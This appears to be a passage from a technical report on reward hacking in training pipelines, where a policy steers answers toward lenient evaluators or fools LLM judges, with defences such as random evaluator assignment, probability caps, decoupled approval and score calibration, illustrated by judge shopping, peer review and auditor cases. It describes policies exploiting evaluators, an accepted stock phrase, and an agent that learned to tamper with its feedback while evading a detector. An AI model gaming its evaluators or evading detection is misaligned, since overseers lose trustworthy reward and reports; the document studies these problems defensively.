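Adding more judges may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Kohli treated the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer for each pair. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, there would have been less than one such pair on average. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

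The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, by the same formula that Xin used for groups of answers. At that level of correlation, a panel of three would be equivalent to about 1.7. Some pairs were ambiguous, but the nine were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. A panel made up of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.9, so mixing developers didn't solve the problem either.

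Evaluators that share instructions can also miss the same faults. In the rubric study, the three models on the panel preferred the policy trained with the strong medical verifier to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate and much longer, and the rubric gave little weight to those faults.

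A policy may learn to fool the panel without training against it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges also fooled the separate judge used as the trusted reference.

The best protection is a different kind of evidence, such as exact tests where available and human review of a sample of the accepted work without the rubric. The developer can also plant answers with known faults among those the panel scores. Even if the panel rejects 60 out of 60 planted answers, its true miss rate on such faults could plausibly be as high as 5%.

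### Combining the results

In the table, "share" means the fraction of answers that the lenient evaluator judges, with the prompts held fixed. The patterns are idealised, and a real run may show several at once.

| Share | Main source of the rise in reward | Scores under random assignment | Effect of removing the feature | Panel's view of newly accepted work | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
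| Rises | Changed routing | Flat | Route changes, but each evaluator's score doesn't | Mostly wrong | Steering |
| Rises | Changed routing, with a loss at constant routing | Fall | Route changes, and scores from each evaluator may improve | Mostly wrong | Steering that also harms the work |
| Rises | Changed routing | Flat | Route changes | Mostly right | Legitimate specialisation, or a blind spot the panel shares |
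| Rises or falls | Constant routing | Rise | Little effect on each evaluator's score | Mostly right | Genuine improvement that also changes routing |
| Flat | Constant routing | Rise | An evaluator's score falls, but the route stays the same | Mostly wrong | Fooling an evaluator |
| Rises | Both | Rise | Route changes, and an evaluator's score falls | Mostly wrong | Steering towards an evaluator the policy can fool |
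| Flat, but rises in the training logs | Little rise at fixed prompts | Vary with the prompts | No effect | No clear change | Shift in the prompt mix |
| Rises with the current router but not with the original | Changed routing | Flat | No effect | Depends on the new evaluator | Router update, possibly drift towards leniency |

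## Assigning evaluators at random

Choosing the evaluator at random is the simplest way to stop a policy from influencing who judges it. A federal court in Texas began assigning judges to patent cases at random in 2022, after several years in which patent owners could pick their judge. The patent owners' response shows how much of the demand for a judge depends on being sure of getting that judge.

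### One judge in Waco

Alan Albright spent nearly two decades as an intellectual property lawyer before joining the US District Court for the Western District of Texas in September 2018. He lived in Austin but set up his chambers 100 miles away in Waco, where the courthouse had no judge. Under the district's rules, he heard every civil case filed in Waco. Patent owners could file suit there against any company with a regular place of business in the district, which includes Austin and San Antonio.

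In the year before Albright arrived, the whole district received 17 patent suits per quarter. Over the next three years it received about 140 per quarter, and in 2021, 25% of all new US patent suits went to Waco. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024), in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?*, describe what drew plaintiffs there. Albright's standard schedule brought cases to trial in about 18 months. The patent office's review board also needs about 18 months to reconsider a patent, and it often declines to do so if a trial will come first, so an early trial date could keep a weak patent from being reviewed. Lawyers also thought Albright was unlikely to pause a case for such a review, or to rule that an invention was of a kind that can't be patented.

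On July 25, 2022, the district's chief judge ordered that each patent case filed in Waco be assigned at random to one of twelve judges. Senators had complained, and the Chief Justice had called for a review. Albright's share of new cases fell from 100% to an average of 11%, and new patent suits in the district fell from 76 a month to 22.

To separate the effect of the order from national trends, Ganglmair and colleagues compared the district with 78 others, using a model of this form:

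suits per month = court effect + month effect + effect of the order × (1 if Western Texas after the order, 0 otherwise) + controls + error

The court effect accounts for lasting differences between districts, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed filings everywhere. The order reduced filings by an estimated 54 suits a month. A second method compared Western Texas with a weighted blend of the ten next most popular patent courts. After the order, filings in the blend stayed roughly flat, while filings in Western Texas immediately fell by about two-thirds relative to the blend. One group of companies had filed unusually many suits just before the order, but excluding its cases only reduced the estimated loss to 48 a month.

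The published version, *Randomly Albright* (Helmers, Ganglmair and Love, 2026), also reports that fewer plaintiffs filed in the district and that those who stayed filed fewer cases.

Even so, 22 suits a month is about four times what the district received before Albright. Some plaintiffs may have filed there for the small chance of drawing him, and others may have had reasons to sue in Western Texas unrelated to him.

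### Multiplying the benefit by the odds

Ganglmair and colleagues explain the drop with a model of a patent owner choosing where to sue. The owner wins at trial with probability ω. After a loss, the court may also invalidate the patent, which costs the owner N in future income. This happens with probability μL before Albright and a higher probability, μH, before other judges. On the other side of the decision, a suit elsewhere might target a company that would pay more. The prize is WL in Western Texas and WH elsewhere, and moving costs k. The owner sues in Western Texas if:

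ρ × ½ × (1 − ω) × N × (μH − μL) ≥ ω × (WH − WL) − k

The left side is the benefit of a lenient judge multiplied by ρ, the chance of getting him. ρ was 1 before the order and about 0.1 after it. The factor of ½ arises because the parties usually settle and, in the model, each side is equally likely to make the final offer. The condition has the same structure as the pressure formula for steering, which multiplies the leniency gap by the change in the chance of reaching the lenient evaluator.

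In the paper's example, a patent owner has a 50% chance of winning a prize of 1 and would lose 2 if the patent were invalidated. The chance of invalidation is 12.5% with Albright and 25% with any other judge. Moving costs 0.05. If the prize elsewhere is 1.2, the benefit of getting Albright is 0.0625 and the cost of staying is 0.05, so the owner files in Waco. If the chance of drawing Albright is only one in ten, the benefit drops to about 0.006 and the owner sues elsewhere.

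Other suits are no longer filed. A defendant will settle only if the owner could credibly go to trial, and each side's trial costs are 0.25 in this example. If invalidation would cost the owner 3 instead of 2, a trial is worth 0.06 to the owner with Albright as the judge, −0.11 after the order and −0.03 in another district, so the suit is worth bringing only if the owner can be sure of getting Albright.

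#### Who left

In the model, owners of valuable but weak patents leave first because they have the most to lose from a stricter judge. The data mostly fit this prediction. A larger family of related patents suggests a more valuable invention, and the average family size in Waco suits fell from 7.5 to 5.3. Requests for continued examination, which the researchers treat as a sign that a patent had trouble getting approved, fell from 0.27 to 0.15 per patent.

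Larger non-practising entities, which are businesses that specialise in asserting patents, were more likely to remain than smaller ones. This contradicted a second prediction, that larger ones would leave more readily because they could more easily sue elsewhere. Ganglmair and colleagues suggest that losing a patent does less harm to a business with a big portfolio. As a group, these businesses cut their filings by about 72%, almost the same as plaintiffs overall.

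It is unclear how many of the suits moved to other courts and how many were never filed. Ganglmair and colleagues found no clear rise in filings elsewhere by the plaintiffs who left Waco. But Helmers and Love (2025), in *Welcome to Waco! The impact of judge shopping on litigation*, estimated that about two-thirds of the suits in the earlier boom would have gone to other courts if Albright had not been available. Two-thirds of 54 is 36 suits a month, enough to raise filings in the rest of the country by roughly a sixth.

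#### What the draw revealed about the judge

Random assignment also made it possible to compare Albright fairly with his colleagues, because plaintiffs no longer decided which cases he received. He scheduled trials 212 days earlier than the other judges. Cases before him settled about as often and as quickly as theirs.

The evidence that Albright was more lenient towards weak patents is thin. Defendants asked the court to reject a patent as covering an ineligible kind of invention in 4 of 164 cases before other judges and in none of his 34. Ganglmair and colleagues call this difference statistically significant and infer that defendants expected him to refuse. But at the other judges' rate, a set of 34 cases would include no such request about 43% of the time.

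Albright's 34 cases are also 17% of the sample. That is well above his monthly average of 11%, and more than a fair draw among ten to twelve judges would probably give him. Some of the cases may not have been assigned to him by the draw.

#### The exception for related cases

The order left such a route open. If a plaintiff already had a case before a judge and filed another over the same patent, the new case went to the same judge. This spared a second judge from learning the same technology, but it also let plaintiffs with cases before Albright keep bringing him more. RPX's *Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases After Judge Reassignment* reported that filings partly recovered after an initial drop, largely because Albright was receiving a disproportionate number of cases.

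Ganglmair and colleagues excluded related cases because they expected their number to fall as the older suits ended. But they identified related cases only from July 25, 2022 onwards, so the earlier figure of 76 suits a month includes repeat suits over the same patents, while the later figure of 22 does not. Total filings must therefore have fallen by less than 71%.

The court later narrowed the exception. According to Patent Progress (2024), an advocacy site that supports random assignment, a new order required plaintiffs to justify any claim that their case was related to an earlier one.

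### Reform in other courts

The Waco order covered only patent cases in one district. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, addressed the wider controversy over single-judge divisions. It advised district courts to avoid rules that make the choice of judge predictable. For suits seeking to block or enforce a law across a state or the whole country, it recommended choosing the judge from among all those in the district.

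Republican senators objected that Congress had left case assignment to each district court. The formal guidance, which appeared a few days after the announcement, described the policy as optional, according to CNN's *Texas federal court district rebuffs effort to curb judge shopping tactic*. The Northern District of Texas, home to several of the most sought-after judges, declined to follow it. Its chief judge wrote to the Senate majority leader that "the consensus was not to make any change", as quoted by Common Dreams. By November 2024, judiciary officials had signalled that they would not pursue a binding rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Drops Push to Curb Judge Shopping After GOP Backlash* (2024).

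One of several bills proposed in Congress would have made the guidance mandatory. Another, the Fair Courts Act of 2023, would have capped the chance of drawing any particular judge at 25%. In the filing model, a cap can work without being very low. The owner in the example above, who could win 1.2 elsewhere, would leave Waco once the chance of drawing Albright fell below 80%. An owner with nothing better to gain elsewhere might stay whatever the cap.

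The most recent proposal, Republican senator Eric Schmitt's *BOASBERG Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require courts to assign cases at random. Its name refers to James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, whom Schmitt calls a "rogue judge" in a statement from his office. That court already assigns cases at random. When members of Congress asked about four of Boasberg's cases, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts replied that the court had confirmed all four reached him by the usual random draw. It added that he had received 5 of the 145 applications for urgent orders filed there between January 20 and June 11, 2025. Court observers don't expect the bill to change much, according to Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*.

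In September 2026 the Northern District of Texas still assigned cases by division, and some divisions had only one judge. The Trump administration was increasingly bringing its own cases there, according to KERA News' *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026). Daniel and Alex Klerman studied suits over immigration policy during the Biden and Trump administrations. They conclude from limited evidence that the 2024 guidance has not curbed judge shopping, according to the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026).

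They recommend drawing judges from the whole country for cases of national importance. This would close a gap in the Waco order, under which patent owners still had about a one-in-nine chance of getting Albright if they filed in Waco and no chance if they filed in any other district. Random assignment stops a party from choosing its judge only if the draw includes every judge the party could have reached.

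### Random draws in a training pipeline

A developer can meet that condition more easily than a court can. If the code picks each output's evaluator at random with fixed probabilities, nothing the policy writes can change its chance of getting the lenient evaluator. The first term of the pressure formula is then zero, no matter how large the leniency gap is.

The lenient evaluator still supplies some of the reward, though, and the policy can still learn to fool it. The payoff from a trick that works on only one evaluator is:

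expected reward from the trick = share of outputs that evaluator scores × chance that it accepts the trick

Suppose the lenient evaluator scores a fifth of outputs and always accepts a certain stock phrase, which the strict evaluator always rejects. Answering with the phrase then earns an average reward of 0.2. A policy whose honest answers pass half the time would lose reward by switching to the phrase, but on problems where they pass only 5% of the time, it would earn four times as much. Random assignment therefore gives the least protection on the hardest problems. It may still keep the policy from using the phrase on every problem. The policy trained by Egashira and colleagues, for example, ignored a trigger word that worked only half the time.

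Lowering the lenient evaluator's share makes these rewards rarer but not necessarily smaller. With GRPO, the only accepted answer in a group of eight gets the same large advantage however often the trick works. A smaller share helps because the policy happens to produce fewer rewarded examples. If 5% of a policy's 256 answers per step contain the phrase, about 13 are rewarded when the lenient evaluator scores everything, but only about 1.3 when it scores a tenth of outputs. That is below 1.92, the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw a policy exploit a pattern in their main runs.

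In pairwise training, drawing evaluators at random makes the policy learn the pool's average preference. In the earlier example, where two reward models preferred a feature 70% and 40% of the time, equal odds of drawing either would make the feature win 55% of comparisons. By the DPO formula with β at 0.1, a feature that starts in 5% of outputs would settle at about 28%, compared with 98% when the router favoured the first reward model. The feature still spreads without steering because the reward models prefer it on average.

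#### One draw for each prompt

The code can draw a new evaluator for every answer or one evaluator for all the answers to a prompt. Neither method rewards steering, but separate draws add noise. In the earlier example, a lenient judge scored both a good answer and a weak one 3 points higher than a strict judge did. If each answer gets its own draw and both judges are equally likely, the weak answer scores higher a quarter of the time, when it gets the lenient judge and the good answer gets the strict one. A single draw for the prompt always leaves the good answer 2 points ahead.

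A shared draw has a cost with pass-or-fail scores. If the lenient evaluator accepts all eight answers, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

#### Exceptions in the code

The related-case rule has counterparts in training software, usually added to save time. A common one is the retry. Suppose the code picks one of two evaluators at equal odds and picks again if scoring fails. The policy can then raise its chance of getting the lenient evaluator from 50% to 100% by writing answers that make the strict one time out. Retrying with the same evaluator, and giving the lowest score if it keeps failing, removes that advantage, but an answer will sometimes lose credit because of a server fault.

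Stored verdicts can have a similar effect. To save computation, a pipeline might reuse an earlier verdict for a very similar answer, or send that answer to the same evaluator. A policy could then return to the lenient evaluator by imitating answers it had accepted, much as plaintiffs returned to Albright by suing again over the same patent.

The developer can check for such exceptions by counting how many outputs each evaluator receives, as the Administrative Office did for Boasberg. After ten steps of 256 answers, with a separate draw for each answer, an evaluator meant to receive 50% of them should have received between 48% and 52%. Its share should also be close to 50% among answers with any suspected steering feature, although checking a rare feature will take more steps.

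#### Starting before the policy learns to steer

Patent owners abandoned Waco as soon as the order took effect because each new suit was a new decision. But a policy that has already learned to steer may not change back. Random assignment removes the extra reward for the steering feature without penalizing it, unless the feature makes the work worse. If the feature lowers the pass rate by 10 points, the natural-gradient estimate with a step size of 0.1 implies that its share of outputs would take about 590 steps to fall from 95% to 5%. If the feature is harmless, only a penalty for moving away from the starting model would tend to remove it.

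A developer should therefore set up random assignment before training begins. If steering is already common, returning to an earlier checkpoint may be quicker than waiting for the policy to unlearn it.

### What random routing costs

Random assignment ignores any information about which evaluator suits which work. Wu and Lu compared BayesianRouter with a router that picked reward models at random. They tested the trained policies on AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to general instructions with those of a reference model. The policy trained with BayesianRouter scored 63.23, compared with 58.39 for the one trained with random routing.

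A loss of nearly five points is substantial, but it comes from one pool of reward models. The loss will be smaller where the evaluators are about equally good and larger where one is much better than the rest. On MATH-500, for example, choosing between the program and the language model with equal probability, instead of always using the program, would lower Youden's index (the earlier measure of an evaluator's accuracy) from 0.90 to 0.70. By Rad and colleagues' estimate, the policy would then need about 1.3 times as many steps.

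Courts face a similar trade-off. Ganglmair and colleagues describe the Waco order as a move from a fast expert who may have been biased to slower judges who know less about patents.

### Capping the odds

As a compromise between a free router and a random one, a developer can let the router favour some evaluators but limit how much it changes their odds of being chosen. Researchers developed a method for this to protect academic conferences, where reviewers sometimes try to get assigned particular papers to favour a friend or block a rival.

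Many conferences give each reviewer a similarity score for each paper, based on the reviewer's past work and "bids" for papers the reviewer wants to review. A program then assigns papers to reviewers to maximize total similarity. Because the same scores always produce the same assignment, a reviewer can bid strategically and be confident of the outcome.

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, replaced the fixed assignment with probabilities. If S is the similarity between reviewer *r* and paper *p*, and F is the probability of assigning that reviewer to that paper, their method solves a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum under limits that are also sums:

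maximise Σ S(r, p) × F(r, p), subject to:

- the probabilities for each paper add up to the number of reviews it needs;
- the probabilities for each reviewer add up to no more than that reviewer's maximum load;
- no F(r, p) exceeds a cap, Q(r, p), that the organisers choose.

A second step turns the probabilities into an assignment. The algorithm finds a closed loop of undecided pairings, then raises some of their probabilities and lowers others until at least one reaches 0 or 1. It picks the direction of the shift at random, with odds that leave every pairing's overall probability unchanged. It repeats this until every pairing is settled, respecting all the limits throughout. Drawing each pairing separately could give some papers five reviewers and others none.

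Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. Each paper needed three reviews. With every probability capped at 50%, the assignment kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity. The calculation took about 41 seconds on an ordinary computer.

They also simulated a dishonest reviewer who bid for one paper and against all the others. Under the standard method, bidding this way raised the eighth-best match's chance of getting the paper from 0% with no bids to 100%. It gave even the hundredth-best match a chance of more than 25%. With the cap, no reviewer's chance exceeded 50%, whatever the bids. Poorly matched reviewers had a slightly higher chance than under the standard method, because the cap spreads each paper's probability over more people. The researchers could not measure how much manipulation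 the cap would prevent at a real conference, since nobody knows which reviewers are cheating.

#### Caps for evaluators

The cap limits the probability of a pairing regardless of who is trying to bring it about. It therefore applies in the same way in training, where the manipulation comes from the work under review, as it does at a conference, where it comes from reviewers.

The table below applies several caps to the worked example with pass rates of 40% and 70%. With only two evaluators, capping the share of one also guarantees a minimum share for the other:

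| Cap on either evaluator's probability | Chance of lenient evaluator, without and with the feature | Gain if the feature costs nothing | Gain if it lowers the pass rate by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% and 90% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 25% and 75% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 40% and 60% | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 50% and 50% | 0 | −0.10 |

Any cap below two-thirds would make training reject the harmful version of the feature. The harmless version would still spread under every cap except 50%, though more slowly.

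A cap alone is weaker when there are more than two evaluators. With a 25% cap across ten evaluators, steering could still raise an output's chance of reaching the most lenient one from zero to 25%. If the developer also gave every evaluator at least a 5% chance of scoring any output, steering could change an evaluator's chance by at most 20 percentage points.

Caps restrict useful routing as much as steering, so how much they worsen evaluation depends on whether the pool contains good substitutes. At a 50% cap, a paper that needs three reviews must have at least six possible reviewers, and a conference with thousands of reviewers can usually find six who know the subject. A pipeline with four reward models may have only one that is good at mathematics, and a cap would then send many mathematics answers to a worse evaluator.

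Most pipelines won't need the linear program. If every evaluator can handle any amount of work, the code can give the router's first choice the maximum probability, divide the remaining probability among the other evaluators, and draw one at random. The full method is useful when capacity is limited, for example when each human grader can assess only a certain number of answers a day.

Random assignment can also keep closely connected reviewers off the same paper. Jecmen and colleagues divided the ICLR reviewers into groups of 15 and barred any two from the same group from reviewing a paper together. The total similarity between reviewers and their assigned papers was no lower than with the 50% cap alone. A developer who draws two evaluators for each output could also bar pairs built on the same underlying model, which are likely to miss the same errors.

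## Removing the choice of evaluator

Random assignment still gives a policy the lenient evaluator some of the time, but the policy can't influence when. Developers can also choose the evaluator before the policy writes anything, or reduce the reward for reaching a lenient one. Regulators have tried versions of most of these measures.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could cause serious pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses the auditor and pays for the report. In a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed these rules for about half of 473 plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

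Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but when independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, 59% of their readings exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

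The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'.

False reports of compliance became about 80% less common. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the improvement came largely from the terms of the work rather than from better auditors joining the scheme. But auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where only 14% of the repeat measurements fell.

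Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extreme readings, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much random assignment achieved by itself. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the repeat visits. If the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, a randomly assigned auditor would still have reason not to measure. The evidence on individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, but this estimate comes from a comparison over time, not from random assignment. Tentative evidence also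 suggests that the risk of a repeat visit mattered. Under the ordinary system, audit firms reported more accurately if engineers had recently rechecked one of their plants.

A frozen reward model doesn't adjust its verdicts to be chosen more often, so taking away the policy's choice won't make the reward model more accurate. The experiment is more relevant to routers that learn from the training loss. Such a router relies more on reward models that agree with the policy, much as plants gave work to agreeable auditors. The equivalent of central payment is to train the router on how often each reward model matches trusted labels for a random sample of outputs. Those labels should come from people or models outside the reference panel, so that the panel remains an independent check.

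### Fixing the evaluator before the policy writes

With a fixed pool of evaluators, the simplest way to take the choice away from the policy is to route on the prompt alone. The code can choose an evaluator when it draws the prompt from the dataset and keep that evaluator for every answer and every later turn, which also prevents the policy from influencing the choice indirectly through its earlier replies.

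An evaluator chosen from the prompt alone may not suit the answer. Huang and colleagues found that a widely used rule-based verifier recognised only 47% of correct answers to general science questions. A router that sent every science question to that verifier would deny credit to more than half of the correct answers. Sending them all to a language model would avoid this but expose every science answer to the model's false positives. Under prompt-only routing, the policy can also still learn which prompts go to a lenient evaluator and exploit that evaluator on those prompts.

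### Letting a separate answer choose the evaluator

A developer who wants the router to keep reading answers can have it read a different answer from the one being scored. The idea comes from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which studies agents that can tamper with their own feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to approve or disapprove of the other, and training uses only the supervisor's score. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the inflated score goes to the other action, which did not cause the tampering.

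Let *k* be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) the supervisor's true score for it, and *c* the corruption caused by the action the agent carried out. The average update is then:

average of [(δ(k) + c) × ∇log π(k)] = average of [δ(k) × ∇log π(k)] + (average of c) × (average of ∇log π(k))

Here ∇log π(k) is the direction in parameter space that makes *k* more likely. The two actions are independent, so the corruption separates into its own term, which is zero because the directions average to zero over everything the policy might do. The remaining update is the one the agent would have received without tampering.

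A training pipeline could sample one extra answer to each prompt, use the router to choose an evaluator for it, and have that evaluator score the eight answers in the GRPO group. The pipeline would not train on the extra answer. In the worked example with pass rates of 40% and 70%, if 5% of answers have the steering feature, the extra answer goes to the lenient evaluator 14% of the time. Each answer in the group then has an expected pass rate of 0.442, with or without the feature, so the gain from steering is zero.

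The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of any action the agent might ask about. Removing the reward for steering doesn't require the equivalent assumption that an evaluator's leniency adds the same amount to every answer's score. Even if an evaluator is lenient only towards wrong answers, the model can't raise an answer's score by using that answer to steer which evaluator judges it, because a different answer determines the evaluator.

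This method requires generating about an eighth more answers. Using one of the eight to choose the evaluator instead would avoid this, but it would give that answer some control over its own evaluator. The chosen evaluator may also be unsuitable for the other answers. In the mathematics pipeline, if the extra answer were boxed, any unboxed answers would go to a program that can't read them. The policy would learn to include the box, which is harmless there, but elsewhere a mismatch could penalise a format that suits the question. The policy can also still learn to fool whichever evaluator it gets.

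Uesato and colleagues tested their method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and can push the blocks that store its feedback. They counted how often each agent tampered:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
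| Approval of the action it carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent couldn't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing rewards with a supervisor's approval and training the agent to consider only the current step. Sampling a separate action then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that could not alter its feedback. With a different learning algorithm, sampling a separate action reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The main results are averages of only two runs.

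The penalty result suggests that developers who punish steering when they detect it may teach the agent to evade the detector. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 46% of episodes without the detector stopping it.

### Blocking escape after a bad result

Many policymakers believed that banks had shopped for lenient supervision before the 2008 financial crisis. According to Rezende, this view supported two measures in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that supervised savings institutions, and made it harder for troubled banks to switch regulators.

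The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012) explains how the second measure works. A bank generally can't switch between a state and a national charter while it is under a formal enforcement order or a less formal agreement about a significant problem. For an exception, the new federal regulator must propose a plan for fixing the problem, and the old regulator must not object within 30 days. If the bank does switch, its old ratings carry over. The agencies expected exceptions to be rare but noted that the ban doesn't cover most conversions. A bank can still switch before its regulator issues an order, although the regulator must then warn the new one about any proceedings likely to lead to an order soon.

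A recent case shows how much the ban depends on the old regulator. United Texas Bank applied to move to the OCC while under an order about its anti-money-laundering controls. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that it did not object. Governor Barr (2026) dissented, writing in *Statement on Conversion of United Texas Bank by Governor Michael S. Barr* that the bank had not made a compelling argument and that its problems were "quite serious". The OCC noted that the Texas regulator had not objected either, which left the OCC free to approve the move.

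Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. But American Banker's *Warren presses OCC to revoke United Texas Bank charter* reports that requirements from the earlier order, including those on staffing and suspicious transactions, carried over to the new charter. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended its own order that September.

One case can't show whether the ban works overall. Rezende's data end in 2012, too soon after the act to measure its effect.

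#### Second looks in a cascade

In training, work escapes a bad result when a second evaluator looks only at what the first one rejected. Suppose that each evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, that their errors are independent, and that half of the answers are right:

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluator calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
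| The first verdict is final | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| A second evaluator checks rejected answers only | 99% | 19% | 1.5 |
| Two evaluators check every answer, and a third settles disagreements | 97.2% | 2.8% | 2.18 |

Rechecking only the rejected answers nearly doubles the false positives. If the developer can't check every answer twice, the second evaluator can recheck a random sample of all the answers and replace the first verdict, whether that was an acceptance or a rejection. In this example, that would leave both acceptance rates unchanged and let the developer measure how often the evaluators disagree.

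The main exception is a program that almost never accepts a wrong answer. At the MATH-500 error rates, requiring the language model to approve every answer the program accepted would reduce the share of right answers accepted from about 90% to 75%, and there would be no wrong answers to remove. It can then be worthwhile to have a second evaluator check only the answers the program rejects. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, this raised test scores by 2.3 points and training time by 25.7%. However, the second evaluator must be hard to fool, because every wrong answer will reach it.

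Another option is to use the second look for measurement only. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of the answers a program rejects to a small verifier, estimates how often the program is wrong, and corrects the training updates accordingly. When the program's mistakes depended on format, the policy scored 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. An answer can benefit from the correction without getting a second look itself, so the policy has less to gain by triggering one.

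For agents that can resubmit work after a rejection, the closest equivalent of the Dodd-Frank rule is to send the new version back to the evaluator that rejected the old one. The equivalent of abolishing a regulator is to remove a lenient evaluator from the pool. Removing it makes sense on MATH-500, where the program is more accurate overall, but much less sense on general science questions, where rule-based programs reject many correct answers.

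### Narrowing the leniency gap

If all the evaluators were equally strict, a policy would gain nothing by choosing between them. Rezende found that banks' ratings improved after they switched regulators, even though the regulators use the same rating scale and are supposed to apply equal standards. A shared scale leaves examiners room for judgment, as a shared rubric does for LLM judges, so the developer needs to measure the remaining differences in strictness and correct for them.

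For pass-or-fail verdicts, rearranging Gupta and Joshi's formula for an evaluator's average verdict gives a correction based on its false positive rate and Youden's index, *J*:

corrected score = (verdict − false positive rate) ÷ *J*

With the MATH-500 error rates, this produces:

| Evaluator | Score for "accept" | Score for "reject" | Average for right answers | Average for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
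| Program | 1.12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Language model | 1.32 | −0.67 | 1 | 0 |

An answer now has the same expected score from either evaluator, so leaving out the box gives no advantage on average. In the studies Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers apply such corrections after GRPO has compared the answers, because the comparison would otherwise cancel them. This order is right when one evaluator scores the whole group. If different evaluators score answers in the same group, the developer needs to correct the scores first, or the leniency gap will affect the comparison.

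The main drawback is noise, which grows as *J* shrinks. The language model's corrected scores for wrong answers average zero but have a standard deviation of 0.94. Correction can still improve training. In one study, estimating reward models' error rates on labelled answers and correcting for them raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

The correction fails when the policy learns a trick that changes those error rates. If the language model accepts a certain phrase every time, an answer containing that phrase earns a reward of 1.32, more than the average of 1 for a right answer. The developer should therefore measure the error rates again during training, on the policy's current outputs.

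#### Calibration that creates a gap

Correcting scores with averages from the training logs can widen a leniency gap, as the earlier example showed, or create one where none existed. Suppose evaluators A and B are equally strict, each giving 8 points to a strong answer and 4 to a weak one. The router sends them the same number of answers, but 80% of A's are strong and only 20% of B's are. In the training logs, A's average score is 7.2 and B's is 4.8.

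A developer who assumes that B is too strict might add 2.4 points to all of its scores, so any answer would gain 2.4 points by going to B. A steering feature that raises the chance of reaching B from 10% to 90% would then raise the expected score by 1.92 points, whereas without the correction it would gain nothing. If the developer had compared the evaluators' scores on the same answers, the correction would have been zero. When human graders can't all score every answer, the developer can estimate the correction by having them all score the same random sample.

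### Using several evaluators at once

When every evaluator scores every answer, the model can't influence which one judges it. Bank supervisors, for instance, gave stricter ratings when they examined banks jointly than when they took turns. But training with three evaluators takes about three times as much computation for evaluation as training with one.

How well the pipeline resists tricks depends on how it combines the scores. With a simple average, a trick that fools one of three evaluators earns a third of full marks. It earns nothing under a majority vote or a rule that counts only the lowest score. Under the lowest-score rule, the answer can still influence which evaluator's score counts, but the policy can't gain from this because the rule always picks the lowest score. The rule also makes training depend heavily on the strictest evaluator. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that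 wrongly accepted only 2% of bad answers but rejected 39.2% of good ones. If that model were one of the evaluators, those good answers would earn nothing under the lowest-score rule, however the other evaluators scored them.

These rules are much less effective when evaluators make the same mistakes. The nine judges in Kohli's study were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.39 between their errors. The table shows the effect for three evaluators that each accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It assumes that all three give the same verdict on 39% of answers and judge the rest independently.

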